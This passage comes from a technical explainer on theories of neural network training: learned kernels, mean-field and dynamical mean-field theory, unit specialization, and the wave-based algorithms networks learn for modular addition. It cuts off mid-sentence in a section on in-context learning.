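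The kernel also kept changing throughout training, although earlier studies had suggested that it settles after a few passes through the data. For about the first half of the first pass, it was nearly constant, and the network performed like its initial kernel. After that, the extracted kernel improved steadily on logarithmic scales.

A kernel that is available only after training a network can't be used to predict that training run, but it may help predict what the network learns next. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) is close to linear in the weights. The pretrained model's kernel is available before fine-tuning starts, so the formulas for fixed kernels could then predict how many examples a new task will take.

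Forecasting the original run requires calculating the learned kernel from the target instead of measuring it. In their staircase paper, Abbe and colleagues do this for a simplified procedure that trains the incoming weights for a short time, freezes them and then trains the outgoing weights. The second stage is regression with a fixed kernel, and the equations for the first stage determine that kernel. In the limit of many inputs, the kernel depends only on the relevant ones. The staircase at the start of this section depends on three signs, which have eight possible combinations, so its kernel reduces to an $8 \times 8$ table. Abbe and colleagues proved that all the eigenvalues of this table are positive, so the second stage can drive the error to zero.

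## Does a mean-field theory of feature learning do more than average?

Mean-field theories can calculate how a network's features change during training. They still treat units as independent draws from one distribution, but training shapes that distribution to fit the task. The approach works best when many units share each role. If only a few units represent a feature, the simplest mean-field theory predicts roughly when the network starts to learn it, but badly underestimates how much the network then improves. Extra order parameters can correct this if researchers know which ones to add.

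### Why dividing by the width moves the weights

In the earlier example of lazy training, a network of width 10,000 divided the sum over its units by $\sqrt{n} = 100$. Each weight had to move by only 1 percent to raise the output by 1. Suppose the network divides the sum by 10,000 instead.

1. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight falls to about 0.0001.
2. If every weight still moves by 0.01 in the helpful direction, the output changes by only $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.0001 = 0.01$.
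3. To change the output by 1, each weight has to move by about 1, which is as large as its initial value.

The width cancels in the last step, so the weights have to move this far at any width. Curvature, which contributed about 1 percent in the lazy network, now contributes as much as the linear terms, so the first-order Taylor expansion fails. The gradients are also smaller, so the step size has to grow with the width to keep training at the same speed.

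In an experiment reproduced by Simon and colleagues, a network of 200 ReLU units learned to imitate a teacher network with three ReLU units on two-dimensional inputs. The network's output was the average over its units multiplied by $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the incoming weights grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions. With $\alpha = 30$, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. Dividing the sum over the units by the square root of the width would correspond to an $\alpha$ of about 14.

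### From a list of units to a distribution

Simon and colleagues credit the idea of dividing by the width to three groups: Grant Rotskoff and Eric Vanden-Eijnden, Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach, and Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*. Mei and colleagues start by writing the output of a network with one hidden layer as an average:

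$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x) \;\longrightarrow\; \int a\,\phi(w\cdot x)\,\rho(a,w)\,da\,dw.$$

The distribution $\rho$ gives the fraction of units whose weights lie near any given values. At finite width it is a set of $n$ points, and in the infinite-width limit it can become a smooth density.

Each unit moves to reduce the error of the whole network. Write $\theta = (a,w)$ for the weights of one unit, $f_\rho$ for the network's output and $y(x)$ for the target. For the squared error, a unit moves downhill on the potential

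$$\Psi(\theta;\rho) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[(f_\rho(x)-y(x))\;a\,\phi(w\cdot x)\bigr].$$

The potential is low where a unit's output would offset the current error. With a suitable unit of time, the distribution then changes as

$$\frac{\partial\rho_t}{\partial t} = \nabla_\theta\cdot\bigl(\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)\bigr).$$

This equation also describes a cloud of dust carried by wind, where the density at a point rises when more particles drift in than out. But in the network, the distribution of the units affects their own motion, because $\rho_t$ determines the error and the error determines how the units move. Mei and colleagues compare the units to the particles of a gas.

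They proved that gradient descent follows this equation closely if the step size is small enough and the width is much larger than the number of weights per unit. Their proof assumes that training uses each example only once. The result also explains why extra units do little harm, since the limiting equation doesn't contain the width.

Training under this equation can get stuck before it finds the best network, even though the loss is convex in $\rho$ and so has no bad local minima. Units have to move continuously through the space of weights. If two groups of units occupy separate regions, the equation can't transfer units directly from one region to the other, even if that would lower the loss.

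Mei and colleagues tested the theory on two clouds of points in 40 dimensions with the same center but different spreads. A network can tell the clouds apart by measuring each point's distance from the center. The problem is the same in every direction, and the distribution of weights keeps that symmetry, so only the length of each unit's weight vector matters. In a network of 800 units, histograms of these lengths matched the calculated curves throughout training. For some spreads, the best distribution places the weight vectors evenly over a sphere. The average of these units can measure distance from the center, which no single one of them can do.

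### The self-consistency loop

The magnet equation $m = \tanh((Jm+h)/T)$ has the magnetization on both sides because each atom responds to the average of all the atoms. In a mean-field network, the quantity on both sides is the whole history of the output during training. One way to find this history is to start with a guess and refine it repeatedly.

1. Guess how the output on every input changes over time.
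2. Draw initial weights for a large number of units, and let each unit respond to the errors that this guess implies.
3. Average the units' outputs to get a new history.
4. Repeat until the history that comes out agrees with the one that went in.

In the second step, each unit responds only to the collective effect of the other units, which physicists call the field. In *Mean field sequence*, an explanatory series from the research organization Principles of Intelligence, Dmitry and Lauren compare a unit to a neighborhood bakery. The economy affects whether the bakery stays open, but one bakery's closing has almost no effect on the economy.

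The comparison also suggests that the method fails when the parts of a system interact mainly with a few neighbors, as in a flat sheet of atoms. Local clusters then form, and one overall field no longer describes the forces on each part. Units in a fully connected layer all contribute to the same output, so the method suits them much better.

### Dynamical mean-field theory for deep networks

In a deep network, the layers above and below a unit change along with it. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, handle this with dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT). Let $h^\ell_{i\mu}(t)$ be the signal entering unit $i$ of layer $\ell$ for example $\mu$ at training time $t$. The main order parameters are a kernel for the units' activities,

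$$\Phi^\ell_{\mu\alpha}(t,s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi\bigl(h^\ell_{i\mu}(t)\bigr)\,\phi\bigl(h^\ell_{i\alpha}(s)\bigr),$$

and a kernel $G^\ell_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)$ built in the same way from the gradient signals $g$, which measure how strongly the output depends on each unit. The kernels compare two examples at two different times, so they record how the network's internal picture of the data changes. Multiplying the activity kernel of each layer by the gradient kernel of the layer above, and adding up the results, gives the neural tangent kernel at any moment. From that follow the network's predictions.

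In the limit of infinite width, these kernels are self-averaging, and the units of a layer become independent draws from a common process. For one unit,

$$h_\mu(t) = u_\mu(t) + \gamma_0\int_0^t ds\sum_{\alpha=1}^P\bigl[A_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)+\Delta_\alpha(s)\,\Phi_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)\bigr]\,g_\alpha(s).$$

The first term, $u$, is the Gaussian signal that arrives through the unit's random initial weights. The second term comes from training. In it, $\Delta_\alpha$ is the remaining error on example $\alpha$, and $\Phi$ is the activity kernel of the layer below. The extra kernel $A$ accounts for the correlation between signals and gradients, which pass through the same random weights in opposite directions. A matching equation describes the gradient signals.

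The number $\gamma_0$ sets the strength of feature learning. When it is zero, the second term vanishes, the signals are Gaussian and the kernel is fixed. At larger values, a unit's signals depend on the errors it helped to correct, and the signals are no longer Gaussian.

A linear network with one hidden layer gives a simple example of such an adaptive kernel. Let the training inputs be perpendicular to each other and of equal length, so that the initial kernel treats all patterns of labels alike. By the end of training, the activity kernel has grown only in the direction of the actual labels, by the factor

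$$\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2\,\lVert y\rVert^2}.$$

With labels of total length 1, the error shrinks 1.4 times as fast at the end of training as at the start for $\gamma_0 = 1$, and 3.2 times as fast for $\gamma_0 = 3$. Linear and ReLU networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, end up performing regression with their final kernel. The formula is the usual one for kernel regression, but the kernel now depends on the labels.

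Bordelon and Pehlevan solve the general equations by repeatedly simulating many single units with a given set of kernels, then averaging over those units to update the kernels. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 2,500 tanh units on ten CIFAR-10 images. The theory matched the distribution of the units' signals before and after training, and it matched the kernels of finite networks almost perfectly from a width of about 500.

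They also compared DMFT with simpler approximations, on a network of five linear layers trained on 100 examples. With $\gamma_0 = 1$, DMFT followed the actual loss, but the fixed kernel and its first correction did not. For small $\gamma_0$, the first correction to the kernel is proportional to $\gamma_0^2$ times the depth. Under the usual scaling, $\gamma_0^2$ equals $1/n$, which gives the depth-to-width ratio of the finite-width theory. The finite-width theory therefore covers the case of DMFT in which feature learning is weak.

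The amount of computation required limits what the theory can predict in practice. With $P$ examples and $T$ time steps, each kernel is a table with $PT$ rows and $PT$ columns, and the computation grows as $P^3T^3$. Each table has a million entries for ten images and 100 steps, and would have $2.5\times10^{15}$ for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and 1,000 steps. The calculation takes less computation than training the network only when the width is much larger than $PT$. The derivation also keeps $P$ and $T$ fixed while the width grows, whereas developers of language models increase data and model size together.

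*A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why some such limit is hard to avoid. As in the finite-width theory, the kernel's change depends on second derivatives of the network, the change in those depends on third derivatives, and so on. Fixed-kernel theory stops this chain at the first step by holding the kernel constant. Theories of feature learning use a limit or a simplifying assumption under which the remaining terms vanish or average out. DMFT therefore needs self-averaging to close its equations, as well as to smooth the final answer.

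### Units trained alone

Dmitry and Lauren tested the self-consistency loop directly. They trained a network with one hidden layer on an unlimited supply of two-dimensional inputs. Each hidden unit has two incoming weights, so the layer can be drawn as a cloud of points in a plane. After joint training, the cloud formed a cloverleaf.

Next they froze this network and trained 2,048 new units independently, each from its own random start. Each new unit learned only to correct the frozen network's remaining errors. Plotted together, the new units formed the same cloverleaf, and as a network they had nearly the same loss as the original. When the frozen background came from a network closer to a Gaussian process, the new units did not line up with it, so the cloverleaf depends on having the right field.

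The experiment shows that units don't need to coordinate with each other once the field exists, but it leaves open whether they could have produced the field separately, since the field came from a network whose units had trained together. The test also depends on the frozen network's remaining error, because a perfect fit would have left the new units with nothing to learn. The comparison was mainly visual, on a problem small enough to draw.

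### Independent units in a structured field

These results fit Weaver's description of disorganized complexity well, because the final weights of any one unit are unpredictable but the averages are orderly. Given the field, the units are independent, much as insurance claims are independent once one knows how severe an epidemic is. An epidemic makes the insurer's total payout hard to predict because its severity varies at random. But the field in a very wide network is practically the same for every random seed, so the averages stay predictable even though every unit responds to it.

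But the field contains information about the task, and a gas has no equivalent. The field can also divide the units into groups. In the experiment with 200 units, the clusters lay along the directions of the teacher's three units, so each cluster reproduced one part of the teacher's function. A theory that predicts such clusters derives a simple division of labor among the units.

For a network with one hidden layer, the distribution $\rho$ contains everything that affects the output. The output is a sum over units, so it depends on which units are present but not on their order, and two networks with the same $\rho$ compute the same function.

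Averaging can discard more structure in a deep network than in a shallow one, because it matters which units in one layer connect strongly to which units in the next. DMFT keeps only the kernels of each layer, which measure how similarly the layer treats two inputs but don't identify the units responsible. In the infinite-width limit, the kernels are enough to determine the output. Dmitry and Lauren nevertheless expect mean-field theory to work best for shallow networks, or for shallow mechanisms within deep ones, and to be less useful where depth is essential.

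### When a few units carry a feature

The argument from averages works only if there are many units in each role. If each of $n$ units independently takes a role with probability $p$, the number that do so has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$, the same formula as for the insurer. This is 1 percent when 5,000 of 10,000 units are expected to take the role, and 33 percent when 9 of 512 are.

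In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU networks with weight decay and added noise until the networks reached a statistical equilibrium, then compared them with a mean-field theory of that equilibrium. In one network, trained on the product of 4 of its 35 inputs, exactly 9 of the 512 units came to represent the target. At this width, treating the units as independent is only an approximation.

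The theory predicted that feature learning would begin abruptly once the training set was large enough or the noise weak enough, as it did in the experiments. A fixed kernel gave only a gradual rise. After the onset, however, the real network's error fell much faster than the theory predicted.

Göring and colleagues attribute the gap to competition between units.

1. By chance, some units start out slightly better aligned with the target, so they receive larger gradients and improve faster.
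2. Their progress reduces the error that all the units respond to.
3. The other units then receive a weaker signal, and weight decay pulls them back towards zero.

Their mean-field theory draws every unit from the same distribution and pushes them all toward the same average alignment, which mostly removes this competition. Independence would also make the real network less accurate. If nine equally strong units produced the output and their number varied by 33 percent, the squared error would be about 11 percent of the target's power. To reduce that error, the specialized units have to compensate for each other's strengths.

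Göring and colleagues repaired the theory by giving each of the 35 inputs its own typical weight size, set by another self-consistency condition. The more weight the units place on an input, the less the theory penalizes weight on it, so a small initial preference grows. The units remain independent of each other. With these 35 additional order parameters, the theory closely reproduced both the position and the sharpness of the transition across a range of noise levels and dataset sizes.

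The result can support either side of the argument. An average over independent units can describe specialization quantitatively, even when fewer than 2 percent of the units specialize. But the adjustable penalties stand in for interactions that the approximation removed. They don't correspond to anything in the network, because training penalized all the weights equally. Göring and colleagues chose them after examining how the trained networks differed from the theory, and they warn that the method may work best on tasks with only a few relevant inputs.

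Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, try to predict which kind of feature learning will occur. They allow each unit in each layer to follow one of three patterns. It can stay as it was in the random network, it can keep a Gaussian signal that becomes stronger in the direction of a useful feature, or it can specialize by taking on a definite nonzero response to one feature. Units in the same layer may follow different patterns.

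To compare the patterns, Rubin and colleagues estimate the probability that a random network already matches the target. If this probability is $e^{-E}$, the number of training examples needed is at least roughly proportional to $E$. Each pattern gives an estimate of $E$, and the lowest estimate indicates both how the network will learn and how much data it needs. They applied the method to two- and three-layer networks, convolutional networks, and attention heads (the transformer components that move information between tokens). The method predicts how the data requirement grows with quantities such as the width, but not the exact error. It also requires a list of patterns as input, which came from earlier, more detailed theories.

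Specialization can minimize the weight penalty for learning a product of three inputs. While a unit's weights are small, its contribution to the product is proportional to $w_1w_2w_3$, and the penalty on those weights is proportional to the sum of their squares. One hundred units with relevant weights of 0.1 have the same total penalty as one unit with relevant weights of 1, but together they contribute only $100\times0.1^3 = 0.1$, while the single unit contributes about 1. For a target that depends linearly on one input, it is better to spread the weight across many units, because the hundred units contribute $100\times0.1 = 10$, ten times as much as the single unit.

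Helias and colleagues mention an analysis of networks with very weak output weights, in which the form of the internal representations also depends on the nonlinear function the units apply. Rubin and colleagues cite Alexander van Meegen and Haim Sompolinsky for solutions that combine several patterns.

*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies a student network with the same shape as its teacher. The width grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights. Above a certain amount of data, units of the student begin to match particular units of the teacher, and this specialization doesn't rely on many units sharing a role. In deep networks, the first layers specialize before the later ones, and within a layer some units specialize before others.

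The order parameters are overlaps that measure how closely the student's weights match the teacher's. Each overlap sums contributions from all of a unit's incoming weights, so it can be self-averaging even for one unit if the inputs have many dimensions. In an experiment with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, the specialized network outperformed a model with fixed random features that had about three times as many parameters.

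That experiment started the student close to the teacher to find the best achievable error. Ordinary training can get stuck in worse solutions, which the theory also predicts. Each unit of the student learns a particular job, but because the teacher's weights are also random, the jobs have no organization beyond the layers. A harder test is a task that requires a specific algorithm, such as modular addition.

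### The Discretization Hypothesis

Many theorists study infinite networks because they think large practical networks approximate them. Simon and colleagues call this belief the Discretization Hypothesis. They compare a finite network to a numerical solution of a differential equation, which replaces continuous space and time with a grid. A finer grid takes more computation and comes closer to the continuous process. In a network, width and depth take the place of space and time, and the step size and the amount of data may work the same way.

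For width, the comparison has solid mathematical support. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the classic argument that if $k$ units are drawn at random from an infinitely wide network and averaged, the squared error falls as $1/k$. *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the picture to deep networks by replacing the sum in each layer with an integral. In the comments on *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry argues that a sample of $n$ units is accurate to within about $\log(n)/\sqrt{n}$ on almost all inputs, even if it covers only a small part of a complicated distribution. He adds that narrow networks that rely on superposition fall outside the usual mean-field setting.

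A practical deep network could be approximated by more than one infinite network. In a residual network, one can scale each layer's contribution by $1/L$ or by $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. Simon and colleagues report that the two resulting infinite-depth limits lead to qualitatively different solutions in transformers, and that theorists don't yet know which is more important. For the simpler case of linear residual networks, *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) shows that taking width or depth to infinity first gives the same result, and that the error from finite depth falls as $1/\sqrt{L}$.

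The hypothesis implies that being finite usually makes a network worse and is worthwhile only because it saves data, memory and computation. Simon and colleagues say one could refute it by showing that finite size has a general benefit that nothing else can provide. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran found that the error of their image classifiers rose when the networks became too wide, but those networks were approaching the fixed-kernel limit. A wide network can keep learning features if one divides its output by the width, so their result doesn't show a benefit that requires a small network.

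A stronger counterexample would use the mean-field scaling, with the step size and weight decay tuned separately at every width. If networks of intermediate width then beat all wider ones on many tasks, and noise, early stopping and an explicit constraint all failed to give the wide networks the same advantage, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. It would still be hard to refute conclusively, because it fails only if nothing else can provide the benefit, and its defenders could always propose another remedy to try.

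Counting specialized units at several widths would be an easier test of whether a distribution of units is the right limit. Suppose 9 of 512 units carry a feature. If the limit is right, a network ten times as wide should have about 90 such units, so their share of the distribution stays small but stable. If the number instead stays near nine at every width, their share shrinks to zero as the network widens, and the limiting distribution would omit the units that produce the output.

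## Has a statistical theory derived a specific learned algorithm?

Statistical theory has mostly derived the algorithm that networks learn for addition modulo a prime number. The symmetry of the task determines which waves a network uses to add, and statistical mechanics predicts when those waves appear. Explaining why each unit ends up with a single wave requires other mathematics. The statistical theory describes how units are distributed across many trained networks, but it can't identify which unit has which wave in a particular network. Most tasks lack the exact symmetry that the calculation requires.

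### Adding by angles

Addition modulo $p$ means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by $p$. With $p = 7$, for example, $5 + 4$ gives 2. The network receives the numbers $a$ and $b$ as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. It outputs one of $p$ possible answers.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo $p = 113$, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, then worked out its method from its weights. The transformer places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. With $p = 7$, for example, neighboring numbers on the circle would be $360/7 \approx 51.4$ degrees apart.

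1. The number 5 becomes an angle of 257.1 degrees and 4 becomes 205.7 degrees. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
2. Multiplying these values gives the cosine and sine of the combined angle, since $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$ and a similar rule holds for the sine. The combined angle is 462.9 degrees, the same position as 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2.
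3. Each possible answer $c$ gets a score equal to the cosine of the angle between it and the combined angle. The score is 1 for $c = 2$ and lower for every other answer.

The nearest wrong answers score 0.62 here, but with $p = 113$ they would score 0.998, which is too close to the right answer to be reliable. The network therefore repeats the calculation at several frequencies. At frequency $k$, neighboring numbers are $k$ times as far apart in angle, so different wrong answers score well at different frequencies. With $p = 7$ there are three distinct frequencies:

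| Distance from the right answer | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Nanda and colleagues found that their network used only five of its 56 possible frequencies. When they removed everything else from its output, the loss fell by 70 percent. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 responded almost entirely to one frequency.

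### The delayed jump

The network soon answered all its training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the wave mechanism developed well before the jump, starting after about 1,400 passes. The jump came between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, while weight decay was removing the memorized answers. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, the network never generalized. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that the general solution takes longer to learn than memorization but uses the weights more efficiently, so weight decay eventually favors it.

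Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would happen. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) calculates exactly the probability of grokking and the distribution of its timing for simpler models that learn local rules. A theory of modular addition also has to derive the waves that the network learns.

### How symmetry selects the waves

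*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) studies a network with one hidden layer, whose units square their input and have separate weights for $a$ and $b$. The network is trained with weight decay and random noise until it reaches a statistical equilibrium. Each set of weights then has the same probability as in Bayesian inference. The prior makes small weights more probable, the data make weights that fit them more probable, and the noise strength $\sigma^2$ sets how much error is tolerable. Lowering the noise has much the same effect as adding data.

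As in the mean-field theories of the previous section, each unit is an independent draw that responds to the remaining error of the whole network. The action for one unit is

$$S(w) = \frac{|w|^2}{2\sigma_w^2} - \frac{\sigma_a^2}{2n}\,\Bigl\lVert \sum_\mu t_\mu\,\phi(w\cdot x_\mu)\Bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $t_\mu$ is the average network's remaining error on example $\mu$, divided by $\sigma^2$, and $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_a^2$ set the strength of the weight decay. The first term penalizes large weights. The second lowers the action of units whose activity matches the remaining error, which makes them more probable.

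The action depends on all the weights of a unit at once, but two symmetries of the complete addition table simplify it.

- Adding one number to every $a$ and another to every $b$ shifts all the answers by the sum of the two and leaves the table as a whole unchanged. The kernel must have the same symmetry. Its eigenfunctions are therefore waves, because a shift changes only a wave's phase.
- Multiplying $a$, $b$ and the answer by the same nonzero number also preserves the table. With $p = 7$, doubling turns $3 + 4 = 0$ into $6 + 1 = 0$. This changes the frequency of a wave, and because $p$ is prime, it can turn any nonzero frequency into any other. All the frequencies in the target therefore have the same eigenvalue.

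The average network's error is therefore always the target multiplied by a single number $\epsilon$, which starts at 1 and falls as the network learns. One self-consistency equation for $\epsilon$ replaces the equations for all the weights.

A fixed kernel has the same waves as eigenfunctions, but it can't give the useful ones larger eigenvalues. Multiplying $a$ and $b$ by different numbers also leaves the kernel unchanged, and this extra symmetry gives every combination of a frequency in $a$ with a frequency in $b$ the same eigenvalue. For $p = 113$, there are 12,544 such combinations. By the budget rule for kernels, training on 30 percent of the table gives each one a learnability of at most 0.31, so a fixed kernel needs nearly the whole table.

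### A mixture of two kinds of unit

Suppose a unit's weights for $a$ and for $b$ each contain a wave of frequency $k$ with squared strength $s$. The action for that frequency is then proportional to

$$p\Bigl(s - u\,\epsilon^2 s^2 + \frac{\gamma}{3}s^3\Bigr),$$

where $u$ is proportional to $1/\sigma^4$. The first term comes from weight decay. The second arises because squaring the sum of two waves produces their product, which the task requires. Rubin and colleagues added the third, an extra penalty of strength $\gamma$, to stop the weights from growing without limit.

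When $s$ is small, the first term dominates, so a weak wave costs more than it gains and the unit stays near zero. With low enough noise, a second minimum appears at a large value of $s$. The two minima are equally deep when

$$u\,\epsilon^2 = 2\sqrt{\gamma/3}.$$

With the paper's settings, which include a modulus of 401 and a width of 1,000, this condition gives $\sigma^2 = 0.236$ for a network that has learned nothing yet. Rubin and colleagues solved the full equations numerically and found that the second minimum becomes important at about 0.227.

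The weights don't all move to the second minimum at once. Each wave reduces the error $\epsilon$, which makes further waves less likely to form. Water vapor behaves the same way when compressed. Droplets form, which lowers the pressure, and liquid and vapor coexist. In the network, the mixed phase lasts until the noise falls to about 0.175, when nearly all the weights are at the second minimum and the error has fallen by about 30 percent. Physicists call this a first-order transition, and the $1/n$ series would not capture it.

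Rubin and colleagues calculated the transition points for modular addition without training any networks on the task, though they note that their waves agree with earlier experiments by Andrey Gromov. Dmitry and Lauren therefore overstate the evidence when they call the theory a complete explanation of the modular addition network, verified experimentally to extremely high precision.

The networks they did train learned a target with a linear part and a cubic part. In an ensemble of 200 networks, the transition came near $\sigma^2 = 0.18$, and the measured distribution of weights moved closer to the theory's prediction as the networks got larger. These networks learned the cubic part from 3,000 examples, while a fixed kernel would have needed about 500,000.

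The modular addition theory also assumes training on the complete table. That leaves no unseen pairs, so the calculation can't show the delay between memorizing and generalizing. Rubin and colleagues observed this delay in the cubic task when they trained networks of width 700 on only 600 examples.

Another simplification is that the extra penalty treats the frequencies within a unit as independent. Taken literally, the equations then imply that every unit carries every frequency once the transition is complete, whereas units in trained networks usually settle on one. Rubin and colleagues report similar qualitative results with a more natural penalty, but only from an approximate calculation.

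### Why each unit settles on one frequency

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derived the single frequency without statistical mechanics. A network's margin is the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, measured on the input pair where this amount is smallest. When the penalty on large weights is very weak, the best network is the one with the largest margin relative to the total size of its weights.

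Averaged over all pairs, a unit's contribution to the margin is a sum over frequencies. Each term is the product of three wave strengths, one for $a$, one for $b$ and one for the answer. Suppose the squares of all the strengths must add up to 1. If the unit uses one frequency with three equal strengths, each strength is $1/\sqrt{3}$ and the product is 0.19. If it uses two frequencies equally, each strength is $1/\sqrt{6}$ and the two products add up to 0.14, so the unit contributes more to the margin by using one frequency.

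Morwani and colleagues proved that with at least $4(p-1)$ units, every network with the largest margin has one frequency per unit and uses all the frequencies. Using them all helps because the totals for the wrong answers are then equally low, as the table for $p = 7$ shows. Networks of squaring units trained by gradient descent came close to the predicted margin. In ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay, about 90 percent of a typical unit's power was at one frequency.

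The proof requires units that square their input, the complete table and an unusual measure of weight size. It describes the best possible network but not how training reaches it. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied fits only part of the result. Most of its units had one frequency, as in the proof, but the whole network used five frequencies instead of 56.

### Which unit takes which frequency

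The multiplication symmetry limits what any average over seeds can predict. Nanda and colleagues' network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Doubling them modulo 113, and treating $k$ and $113-k$ as the same frequency, gives 28, 43, 31, 29 and 9. The two sets must be equally likely over random seeds. A perfect theory of the ensemble could give the probability of each kind of set, but it couldn't predict which set a particular run would use.

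For a given seed, the initial weights can provide the missing information. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues analyzed a two-layer network with small initial weights. Each unit's random initial weights contain every frequency. A frequency component grows faster if it is already strong and if its incoming and outgoing waves are well aligned. Growth accelerates, so a small head start is enough for one frequency to dominate the unit. He, Wang and colleagues proved this for squaring units trained on the complete table. Experiments in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) support the use of squaring units by showing that second-order terms alone are enough for a network to generalize on this task.

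In this setting the units choose their frequencies independently, so averaging can explain how the frequencies are distributed among the units. He et al. trained 512 units with $p = 23$, which has 11 frequencies. Independent choices would give each frequency about 47 units, with a standard deviation of 6.5, and would almost never leave a frequency out. With only 20 units, a given frequency would be missing 15 percent of the time. A wide network therefore almost always covers all the frequencies without coordination between its units.

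That reasoning fails for Nanda and colleagues' transformer. Its 512 hidden units all depend on a shared representation of the numbers, in which only six frequencies were strong. If the units had learned their frequencies independently from the 56 available, they would almost certainly have covered all of them. The surviving frequencies are a property of the whole network and can differ from seed to seed, so a theory that averages over seeds would obscure them.

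When some frequencies are stronger in the data than others, theory can also predict the order in which a network learns them. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) represented each number by a shifted copy of one pattern and derived that a network with small initial weights learns the pattern's frequencies one at a time, strongest first. In their example, the three frequencies had strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, and learning them removed 76, 19 and 5 percent of the loss. The estimated wait before a frequency is learned is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so halving the strength makes the wait eight times as long, other things being equal. With the usual input symbols, all the frequencies are equally strong, so the order depends on the random initial weights.

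### The clock and the pizza

Networks can add angles in more than one way. Researchers call the method described above the "clock". In the "pizza" method, the network takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint lies in the direction of the average angle, which is enough to identify the sum. But its distance from the center depends on the difference between the two numbers:

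$$\cos\!\Bigl(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\Bigr).$$

If the numbers are nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the center and the signal almost vanishes. With $p = 113$ and $a - b = 56$, the distance is only 0.014 at frequency 1. At frequency 2, the two points nearly coincide and the distance is almost 1 in absolute value, so a second frequency provides a usable signal.

The solved models give one reason a network might use one method rather than the other. In the model of Morwani et al., each unit has separate weights for $a$ and $b$, so the two waves can have independent phases. When the outputs of such units are summed over evenly spread phases, the terms that depend on $a - b$ cancel and all pairs get an equally strong signal, as with the clock. He et al. used the same weights for both numbers, and the dependence on $a - b$ remains, as with the pizza.

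Adding up many units still removes most of the unwanted terms in He and colleagues' network. With all frequencies present and phases evenly spread, the score of answer $c$ is proportional to

$$-1 + \frac{p}{2}\,[c = a+b] + \frac{p}{4}\,[c = 2a] + \frac{p}{4}\,[c = 2b],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo $p$ and 0 otherwise. For $5 + 4$ modulo 7, the right answer 2 scores 2.5, the false answers 3 and 1 score 0.75, and the rest score −1. The right answer wins, and larger weights make the network more confident in it.

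In a transformer, the attention layer can multiply signals or add them, so either method is possible. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites evidence that networks without attention can use a different algorithm from the one Nanda and colleagues found. The derivations above don't predict which method a full transformer will learn, because they cover only networks with one hidden layer and no attention.

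### Beyond modular addition

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reverse-engineered a transformer that had learned multiplication modulo a prime and found that the network converts multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, $2 = 3^2$ and $4 = 3^4$, so $2\times4 = 3^6 = 1$. Earlier researchers looked for ordinary waves and found a confusing mixture of all frequencies. The waves become simple only if one arranges the numbers by exponent.

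After this rearrangement the task is addition modulo $p-1$, so the shift symmetry carries over. The second symmetry carries over only partly, because $p-1$ isn't prime for $p$ above 3 and multiplication can no longer turn every frequency into every other. The statistical theory would then need more than one number to describe the remaining error.

Morwani and colleagues extended their proof to other operations with enough symmetry, such as combining two reorderings of five objects. Matrices replace waves, and each unit uses matrices of one type. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had already reverse-engineered networks to study how they learn such operations.

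In-context learning, in which a language model learns a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, is a harder test. Kunin and colleagues derived how a simplified transformer learns to do this for linear regression. Each prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_n, y_n)$ that follow a linear rule, then a new input $x$ whose $y$ the network must predict. The rule changes from prompt to prompt, so the network can't store it in its weights.

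The theory predicts that attention heads become active one at a time. Each takes on one principal component of the inputs, a direction $v_i$ in which they vary with variance $\lambda_i$, and the heads take the directions in order of decreasing variance. After $k$ heads have become active, the prediction is

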